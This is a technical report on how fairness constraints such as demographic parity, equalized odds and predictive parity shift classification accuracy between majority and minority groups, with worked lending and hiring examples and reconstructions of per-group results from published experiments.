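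A perfect model satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, because every group is then in the top left corner of the ROC plot. With an imperfect model, changing thresholds can't raise the lower ROC curve. If credit files predict repayment well for the majority and badly for the minority, the lender can equalize the two groups' error rates only by making worse decisions about the majority.

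Suppose 500 of a lender's 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the lender has only a yes-or-no prediction for each person. Half of the majority repay, and the model's true positive rate for them is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. In the minority, 20% repay, and the true and false positive rates are 60% and 10%. The table shows the most accurate way to satisfy each criterion.

| | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
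|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 90% | 84% | 89.7% |
| Demographic parity | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 90% | 36% | 87.3% |
| Equalized odds | 75% | 84% | 75.5% |

To meet demographic parity, the lender raises the minority's selection rate from 20% to 50%. It approves 150 of the 400 minority applicants it had rejected, and 135 of those 150 default. To meet equalized odds, it leaves decisions for the minority unchanged and lowers the majority's true positive rate from 90% to 60%. It does this by randomly rejecting about a third of the majority applicants it would have approved and randomly approving about 4% of those it would have rejected.

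If the minority shrank to 1% of applicants, demographic parity would lower overall accuracy by only 0.24 points, but equalized odds would still lower it by almost 15. Hardt and colleagues regarded this as an advantage because a lender that bears the loss itself has a reason to collect better data on the minority, however small the group is.

Equalized odds can also lower the minority's accuracy. Suppose the lender could use a looser threshold for the minority, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. The baseline model would not use it, because so few minority applicants repay. Under equalized odds it becomes the best common point, since moving the majority there lowers the majority's accuracy by 10 points instead of 15. The minority's accuracy also falls 10 points, from 84% to 74%. If the model predicts the minority better than the majority, the majority's curve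 limits which common points are possible. The minority then loses accuracy while overall accuracy hardly changes, just as under demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with borrowers grouped by race. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers, the majority. A lender could keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Demographic parity therefore reduced profit the most, although it reduces accuracy the least in the table above. One likely reason is that their lender lost about 4.6 times as much by approving a defaulter as by rejecting a good borrower, so extra approvals hurt profit more than they hurt accuracy, which counts both errors equally.

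### Equal opportunity and rare labels

Equal opportunity drops equalized odds' condition on false positive rates, so the best overall accuracy it allows is at least as high. But accuracy for the minority can be much lower. In the table it falls to 36%, whereas rejecting every minority applicant would give 80%.

The minority has only 100 good borrowers, and the baseline model rejects 40 of them along with 360 defaulters. To raise the true positive rate from 60% to 90%, the lender has to approve 30 of those 40. Without a score to rank the rejected applicants, it must approve 300 of the 400 to do so. Lowering the majority's rate to match the minority's would instead mean rejecting 1,425 good borrowers, which adds far more errors in total.

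A lender with scores would start with the most promising applicants and do less damage, but the imbalance remains. Approving someone who repays with probability q still adds 1 − 2q expected errors, but it now also counts for q good borrowers. The number of good borrowers the lender needs for each point of true positive rate depends on how many the group has, which is proportional to its group share times its base rate. If the minority has the lower true positive rate, balancing the costs in the two groups gives

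1 / minority threshold = 2 + t / (minority share × minority base rate)

1 / majority threshold = 2 − t / (majority share × majority base rate)

where t takes whatever value makes the true positive rates equal. These are the thresholds that Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, list for equal opportunity, in a slightly different form.

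If a minority makes up 10% of the population and half of each group repays, the minority's correction is nine times the majority's, the same ratio as under demographic parity. If only 10% of the minority repay, it is 45 times the majority's. With t at 0.02, for example, the majority's threshold rises to 0.51 in both cases, while the minority's falls to 0.42 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A low repayment rate in a small group therefore compounds the effect of its size. A constraint on false positive rates alone depends instead on the number of people with negative labels, so a small group gets a larger correction when almost everyone in it repays.

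### How levelling down happens

The equalized odds row of the table shows clear levelling down, because the majority loses 15 points of accuracy and the minority gains nothing.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* distinguishes this loss from one that makes another group's gain possible. If a lender had a fixed number of loans, rejecting majority applicants would free loans for minority applicants. The lender in the table has no such limit, and rejects good majority borrowers only to make two rates match. In cancer screening, the same step would mean missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other.

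Levelling down happens because lowering the higher rate closes a gap just as well as raising the lower one, and an optimiser selects whichever change reduces overall accuracy less. Whether a case counts as levelling down also depends on which quantity is measured. Under demographic parity in the table, the minority gets more loans and the majority keeps all of its loans, so selection rates are not levelled down, even though minority accuracy falls by 24 points.

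### Models that use group membership

Yang and colleagues set out to explain why several earlier studies had found levelling down in trained models. They compared the best possible classifiers with and without a fairness constraint, which removes the effects of limited data and particular training methods. Their analysis covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, each imposed on its own and with any permitted gap between groups. It doesn't cover equalized odds, which combines the last two. They use "disadvantaged" for the group with the lower baseline value of the constrained rate, whatever its size.

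If the model can see group membership, the disadvantaged group's selection rate never falls and its precision never rises under the other two constraints, just as under demographic parity. The lender only adds approvals in that group, starting with the strongest applicants it had rejected. In the advantaged group, it only removes approvals, starting with the weakest applicants, so the selection rate never rises and precision never falls. For each group, tightening the permitted gap either extends these changes or has no effect.

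An attribute-aware model under one of these constraints therefore can't take loans away from both groups. It can still take many away from the advantaged group and add only a few for the disadvantaged one, for instance when the advantaged group is a majority with many borderline applicants.

### Attribute-blind models and masked candidates

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that depend explicitly on race or gender. A lender that must comply needs an attribute-blind model, which treats any two people with the same features alike. Yang and colleagues showed that a parity constraint then adjusts the threshold for each combination of features. For demographic parity, the best rule approves a person if their probability of repaying is above

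½ + λ × (probability of being advantaged ÷ advantaged group's share − probability of being disadvantaged ÷ disadvantaged group's share)

Both probabilities are estimated from the person's features, and λ is a positive number large enough to bring the gap within the permitted limit. The bracket is positive when the features are more common in the advantaged group. The rule therefore raises the threshold for people who resemble that group and lowers it for people who resemble the other, whichever group they belong to. Yang and colleagues use the term "masked candidates" for people whose features resemble those of the group they don't belong to.

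Suppose the only feature is each applicant's main job. The lender has 9,500 majority and 500 minority applicants, and the number who repay is in brackets.

| Main job | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Baseline decision | Decision under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 3,800 (1,976) | 50 (45) | Approve | Reject |
| Office | 2,850 (2,565) | 150 (135) | Approve | Approve |
| Seasonal | 2,850 (285) | 300 (30) | Reject | Reject |

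The baseline model approves 70% of the majority and 40% of the minority. Office workers make up 30% of each group, so changing the decision about them would not change the gap. The lender can close the gap by rejecting all factory workers, which adds 192 errors, or by approving all seasonal workers, which adds 2,520. It rejects the factory workers, and both selection rates fall to 30%.

No minority applicant gains a loan, even though the constraint was supposed to help the minority as the group with the lower selection rate. Fifty minority applicants lose a loan, and 45 of them would have repaid. These 50 are masked candidates, because the model can't distinguish them from 3,800 majority factory workers, barely half of whom repay. Minority accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, majority accuracy from 74.8% to 73.2%, and overall accuracy by 1.9 points.

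A lender that can see group membership would do better with the same applicants by rejecting 2,850 of the majority factory workers and changing nothing for the minority. Both selection rates would be 40%, and overall accuracy would fall by only 1.1 points.

A parity constraint can also raise both groups' selection rates when the model cannot see group membership. If 90% of factory workers and 48% of seasonal workers repaid, the most accurate way to reach parity would be to approve the seasonal workers. Both groups would then receive more loans, including loans for the 2,850 seasonal workers in the majority.

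Yang and colleagues proved the general versions of these cases. If closing the gap by rejecting people who resemble the advantaged group always loses less accuracy than closing it by approving people who resemble the disadvantaged group, neither group's selection rate can rise. If it always loses more, neither rate can fall. When neither is always true, the lender does some of both, and the outcome depends on how each group is spread across the features. The disadvantaged group's selection rate can then fall below its baseline under a loose constraint and rise above it under a strict one. Precision can also rise or fall in either group.

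### Reordering people within a group

When a lending model cannot see group membership, an applicant can lose a loan to a less creditworthy member of the same group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) demonstrated this in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, using methods that draw on group membership during training but produce a model that does not take it as an input.

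One study simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An unconstrained model based its decisions on experience, was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. Training with a parity constraint raised that ratio to 105%, but accuracy fell to 74% because the model now favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men with much less.

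Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, 5 of the 43 people the constrained model newly rejected were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants. The number is small and the bias artificial, but the case shows that the effect can occur without an obvious proxy such as hair length.

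Separate thresholds for each group avoid the problem because they always approve the most promising members of each group first. Lipton and colleagues proved that an attribute-blind rule with the same selection rates can never be more accurate than group thresholds. They also compared the two approaches on five public datasets. When group thresholds were set to match the blind model's accuracy, they made selection rates practically equal on four datasets, while the blind method did so on only one.

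Even the best attribute-blind predictor of a numerical score can reorder members of a group, so the reordering is not just a flaw of one training method. Divol and Gaucher (2024) proved this for two groups in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, and also proved that the predictor relies on an estimate of group membership. A model without access to gender can therefore still treat people differently according to how male or female their features look.

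Comparisons between group averages miss this kind of harm. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) splits an index of unequal treatment into inequality between groups and inequality within them. On the Adult income data and a dataset on public health insurance, only one of the fairness methods that act during training had less within-group inequality than an ordinary classifier, with reductions of 2.6% to about 11%.

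### Predictive parity and a more qualified minority

Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, so that the same fraction of approved borrowers repays in each. It can cause reordering even when the model knows everyone's group. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) traces the problem to cases where the minority is more qualified than the majority.

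A lender that approves everyone in a group has a precision equal to the group's base rate. Any threshold that removes the applicants least likely to repay can only raise it. If 90% of the minority repay, no such threshold can bring the minority's precision below 90%. If the lender's approved majority borrowers repay 80% of the time, equalizing precision requires it either to become much stricter with the majority or to approve some minority applicants ahead of others who are more likely to repay.

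Suppose the minority has 500 applicants, of whom 300 are certain to repay and 200 have a 75% chance of repaying. The baseline model approves them all. Of the 9,500 majority applicants, 3,000 have a 90% chance of repaying, 3,000 have a 70% chance and 3,500 have a 10% chance. The model approves the 6,000 with a chance of 70% or more.

Raising the majority's precision to 90% would mean rejecting the 3,000 applicants with a 70% chance of repaying, which adds 1,200 expected errors. Lowering the minority's precision to 80% adds only 250. To do this, the lender still approves the 200 weaker minority applicants but approves only 50 of the 300 who are certain to repay and rejects the other 250. Minority accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, majority accuracy stays the same and overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points.

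Zeng and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, the most accurate rule has to break the order in this way if the majority is large enough and its baseline precision is below the minority's base rate. They also found that this problem cannot occur if every group's baseline precision is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. The best rule then uses ordinary group thresholds. With gender as the group, this condition held for 26 of the 27 face photograph labels they tested, such as "bangs" and "big nose", and failed only for "young". In a simulation that met the condition, predictive parity removed a disparity of 11.3 points and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

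Sufficiency is a stricter criterion that also requires the fraction of rejected people who would have repaid to be equal across groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the best rules satisfying sufficiency, where any exist, are unfair within all groups but one, because they approve some members who are less likely to repay than others they reject.

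## What trained models show

The derivations above compare ideal models based on exact probabilities. Real models learn from limited data by approximate methods, so the minority's loss of accuracy could be smaller or larger than the theory predicts, or fall on another group. Few experiments show directly which of these happens, because most papers report overall accuracy and a parity gap but not accuracy by group. In several cases, though, the reported figures are enough to calculate or bound each group's accuracy.

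### Selection rates under an 80/20 split

Lei and colleagues tested their theorems on datasets sampled so that 80% of cases came from one group and 20% from the other. From the COMPAS dataset, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years, they used 2,500 defendants for training and 750 for testing, with white defendants as the minority. From the Adult income dataset, they used 15,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing, with women as the minority. They trained each model without a parity penalty and then with increasingly heavy penalties.

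The table shows their results without a penalty and with a strong one. The negative rate is the percentage of a group that the model predicts negative, or 100% minus the selection rate. A negative prediction means "will not reoffend" on COMPAS and "earns $50,000 or less" on Adult.

| Dataset and model | Overall accuracy | Minority negative rate | Majority negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 68.0% → 66.8% | 74.7% → 49.0% | 46.0% → 46.3% |
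| COMPAS, logistic regression | 67.5% → 66.4% | 74.5% → 50.2% | 47.0% → 48.1% |
| Adult, neural network | 85.1% → 83.2% | 92.3% → 77.3% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.0% → 80.6% | 88.1% → 69.8% | 67.5% → 67.9% |

(The published results label the Adult groups only as 0 and 1. The higher negative rate fits women, who earn more than $50,000 much less often than men in this dataset.)

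Almost all of the adjustment was to predictions for the minority group. On COMPAS, the neural network's gap narrowed by 26 points, 25.7 of which came from the change in the minority group's rate. The fraction of white defendants, the minority group in this dataset, who were predicted to reoffend rose from 25% to 51%. The theorem that predicts this movement assumes perfectly predictable labels, but the pattern also appeared here, where the model was correct for only 68% of defendants.

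These are prediction rates, though, and a changed prediction can be correct. The drop in overall accuracy gives a rough idea of how many were wrong. On COMPAS, a drop of 1.2 points means nine extra errors among 750 people. If accuracy for the majority stayed the same, all nine were among the 150 white defendants, whose accuracy fell by 6 points. At least 39 of those defendants got a different prediction. If exactly 39 predictions changed, 24 of the new ones were wrong and 15 were right.

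On the Adult dataset, the constrained neural network made 95 extra errors among 5,000 people. If men's accuracy stayed the same, women's fell by 9.5 percentage points. The constrained network predicted that 22.7% of women earn more than $50,000, while Zhao and Gordon put the true figure in the full dataset at 11.3%. If the sampled women are similar, the network must be wrong about at least 11.4% of them.

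The most extreme figure comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model predicted gender, and the two groups were blond people (80%) and non-blond people (20%). When Lei and colleagues penalised the model for predictions that depended on hair colour, the share of non-blond people it classified as women rose from 57.3% to 98.8%. This is probably because blond people in the dataset are overwhelmingly women, so matching the majority's rate meant classifying nearly everyone as a woman.

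The reported overall accuracy is almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. At least 41.5% of the minority, or 8.3% of all the photographs, got a different prediction. If the baseline model had recognised gender well, most of those changed predictions would now be wrong. Either overall accuracy fell by several points, or the baseline model was already poor for non-blond people.

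### Accuracy in a federated test

Lei and colleagues published accuracy for parts of the population in a test of federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. They divided a sample of the Adult dataset equally among four clients. Women made up 80% of the first client's data and 20% of each of the others', so they were 35% of the total.

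| Model | First client's accuracy | Other clients' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, no penalty | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| Shared, parity penalty | 74.8% | 89.9% |
| Trained by each client alone, parity penalty | 79.0% | 88.2% |

The penalty lowered the first client's accuracy by 7.7 points and the others' by 0.4. Average accuracy across all four clients fell by only 2.2 points. The first client would have been better off training its own parity-constrained model, while the others gained from sharing one.

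The first column mixes women's and men's accuracy, because a fifth of that client's data came from men. The baseline figures are also odd. In the experiment by Zhao and Gordon described below, an unconstrained model classified 92% of women and 80.5% of men correctly. At those rates, a client with 80% women should have an accuracy of about 90%, and a client with 20% women about 83%. Lei and colleagues report almost exactly the reverse. Different data preparation might explain this, or the gender labels may have been swapped in this test. If they were swapped, the client that lost accuracy had mostly men, and men were the 35% minority, so the loss would still have fallen mainly on the smaller group.

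### A milder result on the same dataset

Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult dataset without resampling it, so about a third of the people in the data were women. A second network, the adversary, learned to predict gender from the first network's internal representation of each person. The training objective penalised the first network whenever the adversary succeeded, which pushed it towards representations containing little information about gender.

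The published results include the sum of the two groups' error rates and the absolute difference between them, which are enough to calculate both rates. The larger rate is half the sum plus half the difference, and the smaller is half the sum minus half the difference. These rates match the overall error only if the larger one is the men's.

| Penalty weight | Selection-rate gap | Women's error | Men's error | Overall error |
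|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 8.0% | 19.5% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 9.0% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 9.5% | 20.0% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 12.4% | 23.6% | 20.1% |

A penalty weight of 5 closed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points for women and 0.5 for men. Both losses were small, but the smaller group lost more, as the theory predicts. Raising the weight to 50 closed the gap by less than half a point more and lowered accuracy by another 3 points for women and 3.5 for men. At that strength, the penalty seems mainly to have removed information needed for accurate predictions in both groups.

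The lower bound on combined error helps explain why parity reduced accuracy so little here. Zhao and Gordon extended the bound to approximate parity, where the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates minus the remaining gap in selection rates. At a weight of 5, that is 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5 points. The unconstrained model's error rates already added up to 27.5 points, so the bound did not force any extra error.

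At a penalty weight of 50, both groups lost more than 4 points of accuracy, but the gap between men's and women's error rates barely changed, from 11.5 points before the penalty to 11.2 after it. Looking only at that gap would therefore not have revealed the loss. Proportionally, women's errors rose by more than half, while men's rose by about a fifth.

### Accuracy by group and label

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measures how fairness methods affect privacy and accuracy in small parts of the population. It reports that overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 points of the baseline, while accuracy in individual subgroups shifted by up to 33 points. These shifts are not direct evidence that a minority group's accuracy fell, because the subgroups are defined by both group membership and true label, so none of them covers a whole group. Accuracy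 among a group's members with a positive label is the group's true positive rate, and accuracy among those with a negative label is 100% minus its false positive rate.

Calculating a group's accuracy from the two rates also requires the group's base rate. Suleymanov and colleagues give base rates for a synthetic dataset of 2,500 people. The minority is 20% of the population and has a base rate of 90%, compared with 50% for the majority. The table applies those proportions to the rates they report for decision trees in one of their test set-ups.

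| Method | Selection-rate gap | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 points | 85.7% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| Reweighting the training data | 16 | 77.4% | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| Constraint during training | 18 | 75.3% | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| Adding synthetic examples | 15 | 64.6% | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Altering features | 45 | 89.7% | 67.5% | 71.9% |

The second and third rows show a loss concentrated in the minority group. When the constraint was applied during training, using the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, minority accuracy fell by 10.4 points, majority accuracy did not change, and overall accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The majority's selection rate rose from about 52% to 59%, but the changed predictions were right as often as wrong, so the people affected were in effect borderline cases.

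The minority has the higher base rate, so its new errors were mostly missed positives, and its true positive rate fell from 93% to 79%. Altering the features, which is meant to reduce their correlation with group membership, widened the gap here and raised accuracy for both groups.

These are reconstructions that assume the test data had the same proportions as the whole dataset. The 5-point fall in overall accuracy from adding synthetic examples is outside the range Suleymanov and colleagues report, so the real proportions may have differed a little.

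The shifts of about 33 points are also gains. The model correctly classified only 20% of minority members with a negative label before reweighting and about 54% afterwards. Only about 50 of the 2,500 people are in this group, so the improvement did little to offset the losses among the 450 minority members with a positive label.

The real datasets in the same results show much smaller changes. On a bank's marketing records, data on criminal defendants and data on the use of health care, no subgroup's accuracy moved by more than 10 points. The bank's model predicted which customers would open a deposit account, and the largest change was among customers under 25, the smaller age group. Reweighting lowered their true positive rate from 54% to 44% and their false positive rate from 16% to 11%, while the older customers' rates moved by 3 points at most. These changes would lower accuracy for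 the under-25s if more than a third of them opened an account, and raise it if fewer did.

One of the methods adjusted a trained model's scores to satisfy a version of equalized odds, and the accuracy losses it caused followed no clear pattern. Suleymanov and colleagues found that on several datasets the minority's accuracy stayed the same or rose while the majority's fell. Equalized odds can also have this effect in theory.

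### Who gains favourable decisions in tabular data

Chen and colleagues built their 44 tabular prediction tasks from five datasets and four types of model, and repeated each experiment 20 times with a new random split of the data. In 32 of the tasks, a single attribute such as sex divided people into a privileged and an unprivileged group. Pairing these 32 tasks with eight fairness methods gives 256 combinations.

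| Rate | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell | Unprivileged group: rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 52% | 7% | 3% | 64% |
| True positive rate | 51% | 7% | 4% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 7% | 3% | 61% |

The table counts only statistically significant changes. These mostly helped the unprivileged group and hurt the privileged group, which Chen and colleagues call a zero-sum trade-off. In the other 12 tasks, two attributes divided people into four groups. The least favoured group's selection rate rose in 68% of the combinations, and the most favoured group's fell in 49%. The second most favoured group's rate rose about as often as it fell, much like the rates of the groups with middling base rates in the three-group examples.

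Women also received many more favourable predictions in Lei and colleagues' Adult experiment. But the privileged group in Chen and colleagues' 44 tasks often lost favourable predictions, while the 80% majorities in Lei and colleagues' study kept nearly all of theirs. Chen and colleagues divided people by advantage, not by group size, so their counts are weak evidence about whether the smaller group bears more of the adjustment.

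The counts also don't show which group lost accuracy. The method that equalizes error rates after training raised the unprivileged group's average true positive rate from 60.5% to 63.1% and its average false positive rate from 22.9% to 28.7%. At those averages, the group's accuracy would fall unless at least about 70% of its members had a positive label.

### Image classifiers and small samples

In image recognition, fairness methods often lower accuracy for everyone. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of published methods on CelebA, grouping the photographs by whether the dataset labels the person as male. They averaged the results over 13 predicted attributes. These methods reduced the gaps in error rates but lowered accuracy in both groups, with a larger drop for the group that the model had predicted better. All but one also lowered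 the true positive rate.

They explain that a large neural network can classify its training photographs almost perfectly. A perfect model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so both already nearly hold on the training data. A constraint that the developer checks on that data has almost nothing to correct, because the gap appears only on new photographs.

Zietlow and colleagues make this precise by splitting each group's expected error on new cases into three parts:

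- noise, the error that remains because identical cases can have different labels;
- bias, the error that the model makes systematically, whichever training sample it happens to get;
- variance, the error that comes from the particular training sample.

In a simple model, noise and bias make up most of the error, and both are visible in the training data, so equalizing training errors roughly equalizes errors on new cases. In a large network trained to convergence on images with one fixed label each, noise and bias are close to zero. The gap between the groups on new cases is then almost entirely a difference in variance, which is not visible in the training data. Variance usually shrinks as a group's training examples increase in number and diversity, so it tends to be higher for a small group.

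The gaps in the tests still narrowed because a constant or random classifier has equal error rates in every group, so anything that makes a model worse for everyone can move it closer to parity. Zietlow and colleagues suggest, for example, that some penalties may only add noise to training.

Even a perfect model violates demographic parity when base rates differ between groups, so there is still a gap to reduce during training. Zietlow and colleagues limit their analysis for this reason, and note that demographic parity may be enforceable on very accurate models without checking it on separate data.

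Small samples make measured true positive rates imprecise, even for a simple model with a fixed decision rule. The lender in the first example has 5,700 good borrowers in the majority and 150 in the minority, with true positive rates of 90% and 80%. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the measured rate, is 0.4 points for the majority and 3.3 for the minority. With only 15 good borrowers in the minority, it would be 10 points. A training algorithm that makes the measured rates equal is then partly fitting chance variation in a few files, and the rates can differ substantially among new applicants. Because the algorithm also uses these files to choose the rule, the rates look closer in training than they really are.

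This problem seems to affect tabular models less. Chen and colleagues found an average training error of 9% in their 32 single-attribute tasks, so there were still training errors for the constraints to affect. The groups' rates also moved in the same directions on training and test data.

A constraint can also hold for the whole population and fail within parts of it. Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fairness Road*, trained a model for demographic parity on Adult and on COMPAS and measured the gap between groups in each age band. The gap was usually smaller than in the unconstrained model, but it varied widely and sometimes stayed high, especially in bands with few people, such as the oldest, and in bands where one group greatly outnumbered the other. The constraint applies to an average over the whole population, and small bands contribute little to that average.

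To correct this, Grari and colleagues give more weight in the fairness penalty to people whose group an adversary can easily infer from the model's predictions. They warn that the method may put more of the correction on the largest group if these weights can change each group's total share, so they make the weights average one within every group. This warning concerns one reweighting scheme, so it is not evidence that ordinary parity constraints burden the majority.

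### Equal scores, different people

Two models with the same overall accuracy and parity can change decisions for different people. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two corrected versions of a biased model. The first rejects a man whom the biased model had accepted, and the second accepts a woman whom the biased model had rejected. Both have the same accuracy and ratio of selection rates, but the first accepts a third of the applicants and the second accepts two thirds.

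They then trained models with several fairness methods on five tabular datasets, tuning them to reach similar accuracy and parity. For each dataset, they calculated the overlap between methods as the number of people whose prediction every method changed, divided by the number whose prediction at least one method changed. The overlap was below 9% on all five datasets, and below 2% for demographic parity on a credit dataset.

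The low overlap on the credit dataset is weak evidence that the methods change different people's predictions. One method changed 0.4% of predictions on average and another changed 18.4%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2.3% even if the second method had affected everyone the first did. On Adult, the methods changed between 8.6% and 18.9% of predictions, which puts the same limit at about 45%. An overlap below 9% there is evidence that the methods do change different people's predictions.

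The same method can also affect different people each time it is run. Krco and colleagues ran each method ten times. On Adult, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues changed 18.9% of predictions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had a changed prediction in all ten, probably in large part because its final model is randomised. The algorithm was far more consistent on COMPAS, where it changed 31.1% of predictions in an average run and 29.7% in all ten. One method that adjusts predictions after training is deterministic, so it changed the same people's predictions every time.

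The same loss of accuracy for a minority group can fall on different members in different models. A developer who picks between two models with equal scores may also be unknowingly choosing which group loses accuracy.

### When the minority's loss is concentrated

The clearest cases of accuracy loss concentrated in one group came from methods that had to close a wide gap in selection rates between a large group and a small one. The gap was 40 percentage points in the synthetic data of Suleymanov and colleagues and about 21 points within each client in the federated test. If the baseline selection rates are nearly equal, demographic parity requires little change and lowers accuracy little for any group.

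The type of constraint also matters. On CelebA, demographic parity almost completely changed the smaller group's predictions, while methods aimed at equal error rates lowered accuracy in both groups. One experiment grouped people by hair colour and the other by gender, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with the theory.

Very strong fairness penalties can spread the accuracy loss more evenly between groups. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, women lost nearly three times as much accuracy as men until the parity gap had almost closed, and after that both groups lost similar additional amounts. A developer who tests only the strongest penalty could conclude that the groups share the loss equally, although a weaker penalty would have achieved almost the same parity with a smaller loss that fell more heavily on women.

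The evidence on group size is weaker. In the federated test, the smaller group was 35% of the population, and the client where it was concentrated lost 7.7 points. Zhao and Gordon found a loss of only 1.5 points at a moderate penalty on the same dataset, where the smaller group was 33% and the gap to close was similar. Group size can't explain that difference, which must come from the training method, the data preparation or the way each study divided the population. An experiment to isolate the effect of size would have to vary the minority's share while keeping the method and each group's data the same.

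## Whether lower measured accuracy is a harm

So far, this report has counted a prediction as wrong whenever it differed from the recorded label, and has treated more wrong predictions as a loss for the group. Calling that loss a harm assumes that the recorded label is the right target, that a wrong prediction leaves the person worse off, that parity gives the group no benefit that outweighs the errors, and that the developer could have avoided the errors. Each of these assumptions holds in some settings but not in others.

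### Biased labels

A loan record shows whether payments arrived, but a hiring record may only show whether a manager thought someone was good, and a prejudiced manager can mark qualified people as unqualified. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) calls this label bias, where the recorded label is a noisy stand-in for a fair label that nobody observed and is on average less favourable to the disadvantaged group. Label bias distorts error counts because developers compare predictions with the recorded labels. Measurement bias distorts the features but not the labels, so developers can still count errors properly.

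Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from a minority group, and half of each group is qualified. The best possible model approves half of each group and classifies 90% of each group correctly. It approves 250 minority applicants, of whom 225 are qualified, and rejects the other 250, of whom 25 are qualified. The managers who supplied the labels judged the majority correctly but marked 60% of the qualified minority applicants as unqualified, regardless of their features. Of the 250 minority applicants the best model would approve, 90 are therefore recorded as qualified and 160 as unqualified. A model trained for accuracy on these records rejects every minority applicant.

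| | Minority accuracy, recorded labels | Minority accuracy, true labels | Overall accuracy, recorded labels | Overall accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 80% | 50% | 89.5% | 88% |
| Best possible model | 66% | 90% | 88.8% | 90% |

Switching to the best model lowers the minority's measured accuracy by 14 points but raises its true accuracy by 40 points. Overall measured accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, so judged by measured accuracy alone, this looks the same as the hidden losses in the earlier examples.

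The employer can't tell from the data whether the 14-point loss is real. If the managers had been right, the loss would be real and the records would be identical. To find out, the employer needs outside information, such as how the managers made their judgements or how rejected candidates performed elsewhere.

The amount of label bias also matters. In this example, the baseline model rejects the whole minority only when managers mislabel more than 44% of its qualified members, because until then recorded positives still outnumber recorded negatives among the 250. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers flipped a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. For logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the group, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate) was 0.67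 with no labels flipped, 0.68 with a fifth flipped, and 0.58 with four fifths flipped. On Adult, with gender as the group, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 with all of them flipped.

### When a constraint recovers the best model

In the hiring example, a fairness constraint would lead the employer to the best model. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved a general result of this kind for equal opportunity.

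Their argument has two steps. First, the best model satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records. The managers mislabelled qualified people at the same rate whether or not the model would approve them, so the recorded true positive rate is still 90% in both groups. Second, under the constraint, the employer can reject the whole minority, as the baseline model does, only if it also rejects the whole majority. That would remove 70 recorded errors in the minority but add 3,800 in the majority, so rejecting the whole minority would no longer reduce the total number of recorded errors.

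For label bias alone, the condition in their theorem simplifies to

e + p × f × (1 − e) < ½

where e is the best model's error rate, p is the minority's share and f is the fraction of qualified minority members with a wrong label. The left side is the fraction of recorded negatives among all the people the best model approves. It is 12.7% in the example. Without the constraint, the same fraction has to be below one half within the minority alone, where it is 64%.

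Recovery is easier when the minority is small, because the majority's correct labels then largely determine the common rate. When the minority's labels are also correct, the same weighting shifts the accuracy loss to the minority.

The full theorem also covers data that is missing some of the minority's examples, with positives and negatives missing at different rates. Equal opportunity recovers the best model however severe the bias is, if the minority is at most a quarter of the population, the best model's error rate is below one third, and some correctly labelled positives and some negatives remain.

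The assumptions are strong. Both groups must have the same base rate, and the best model must have the same error rate in each. Neither its errors nor the mislabelling can depend on the features. The training data must be unlimited, and group membership must be included in the data or inferable from it. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at very different rates. If the true base rates differ, a constraint can push the employer away from the best model.

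The choice of criterion also matters, because equalized odds can reject the best model when labels are biased. Each qualified person whom a manager mislabelled as unqualified counts as a false positive when the model approves them. In the hiring example, the best model's recorded false positive rate is 40% in the minority and 10% in the majority, so it violates equalized odds.

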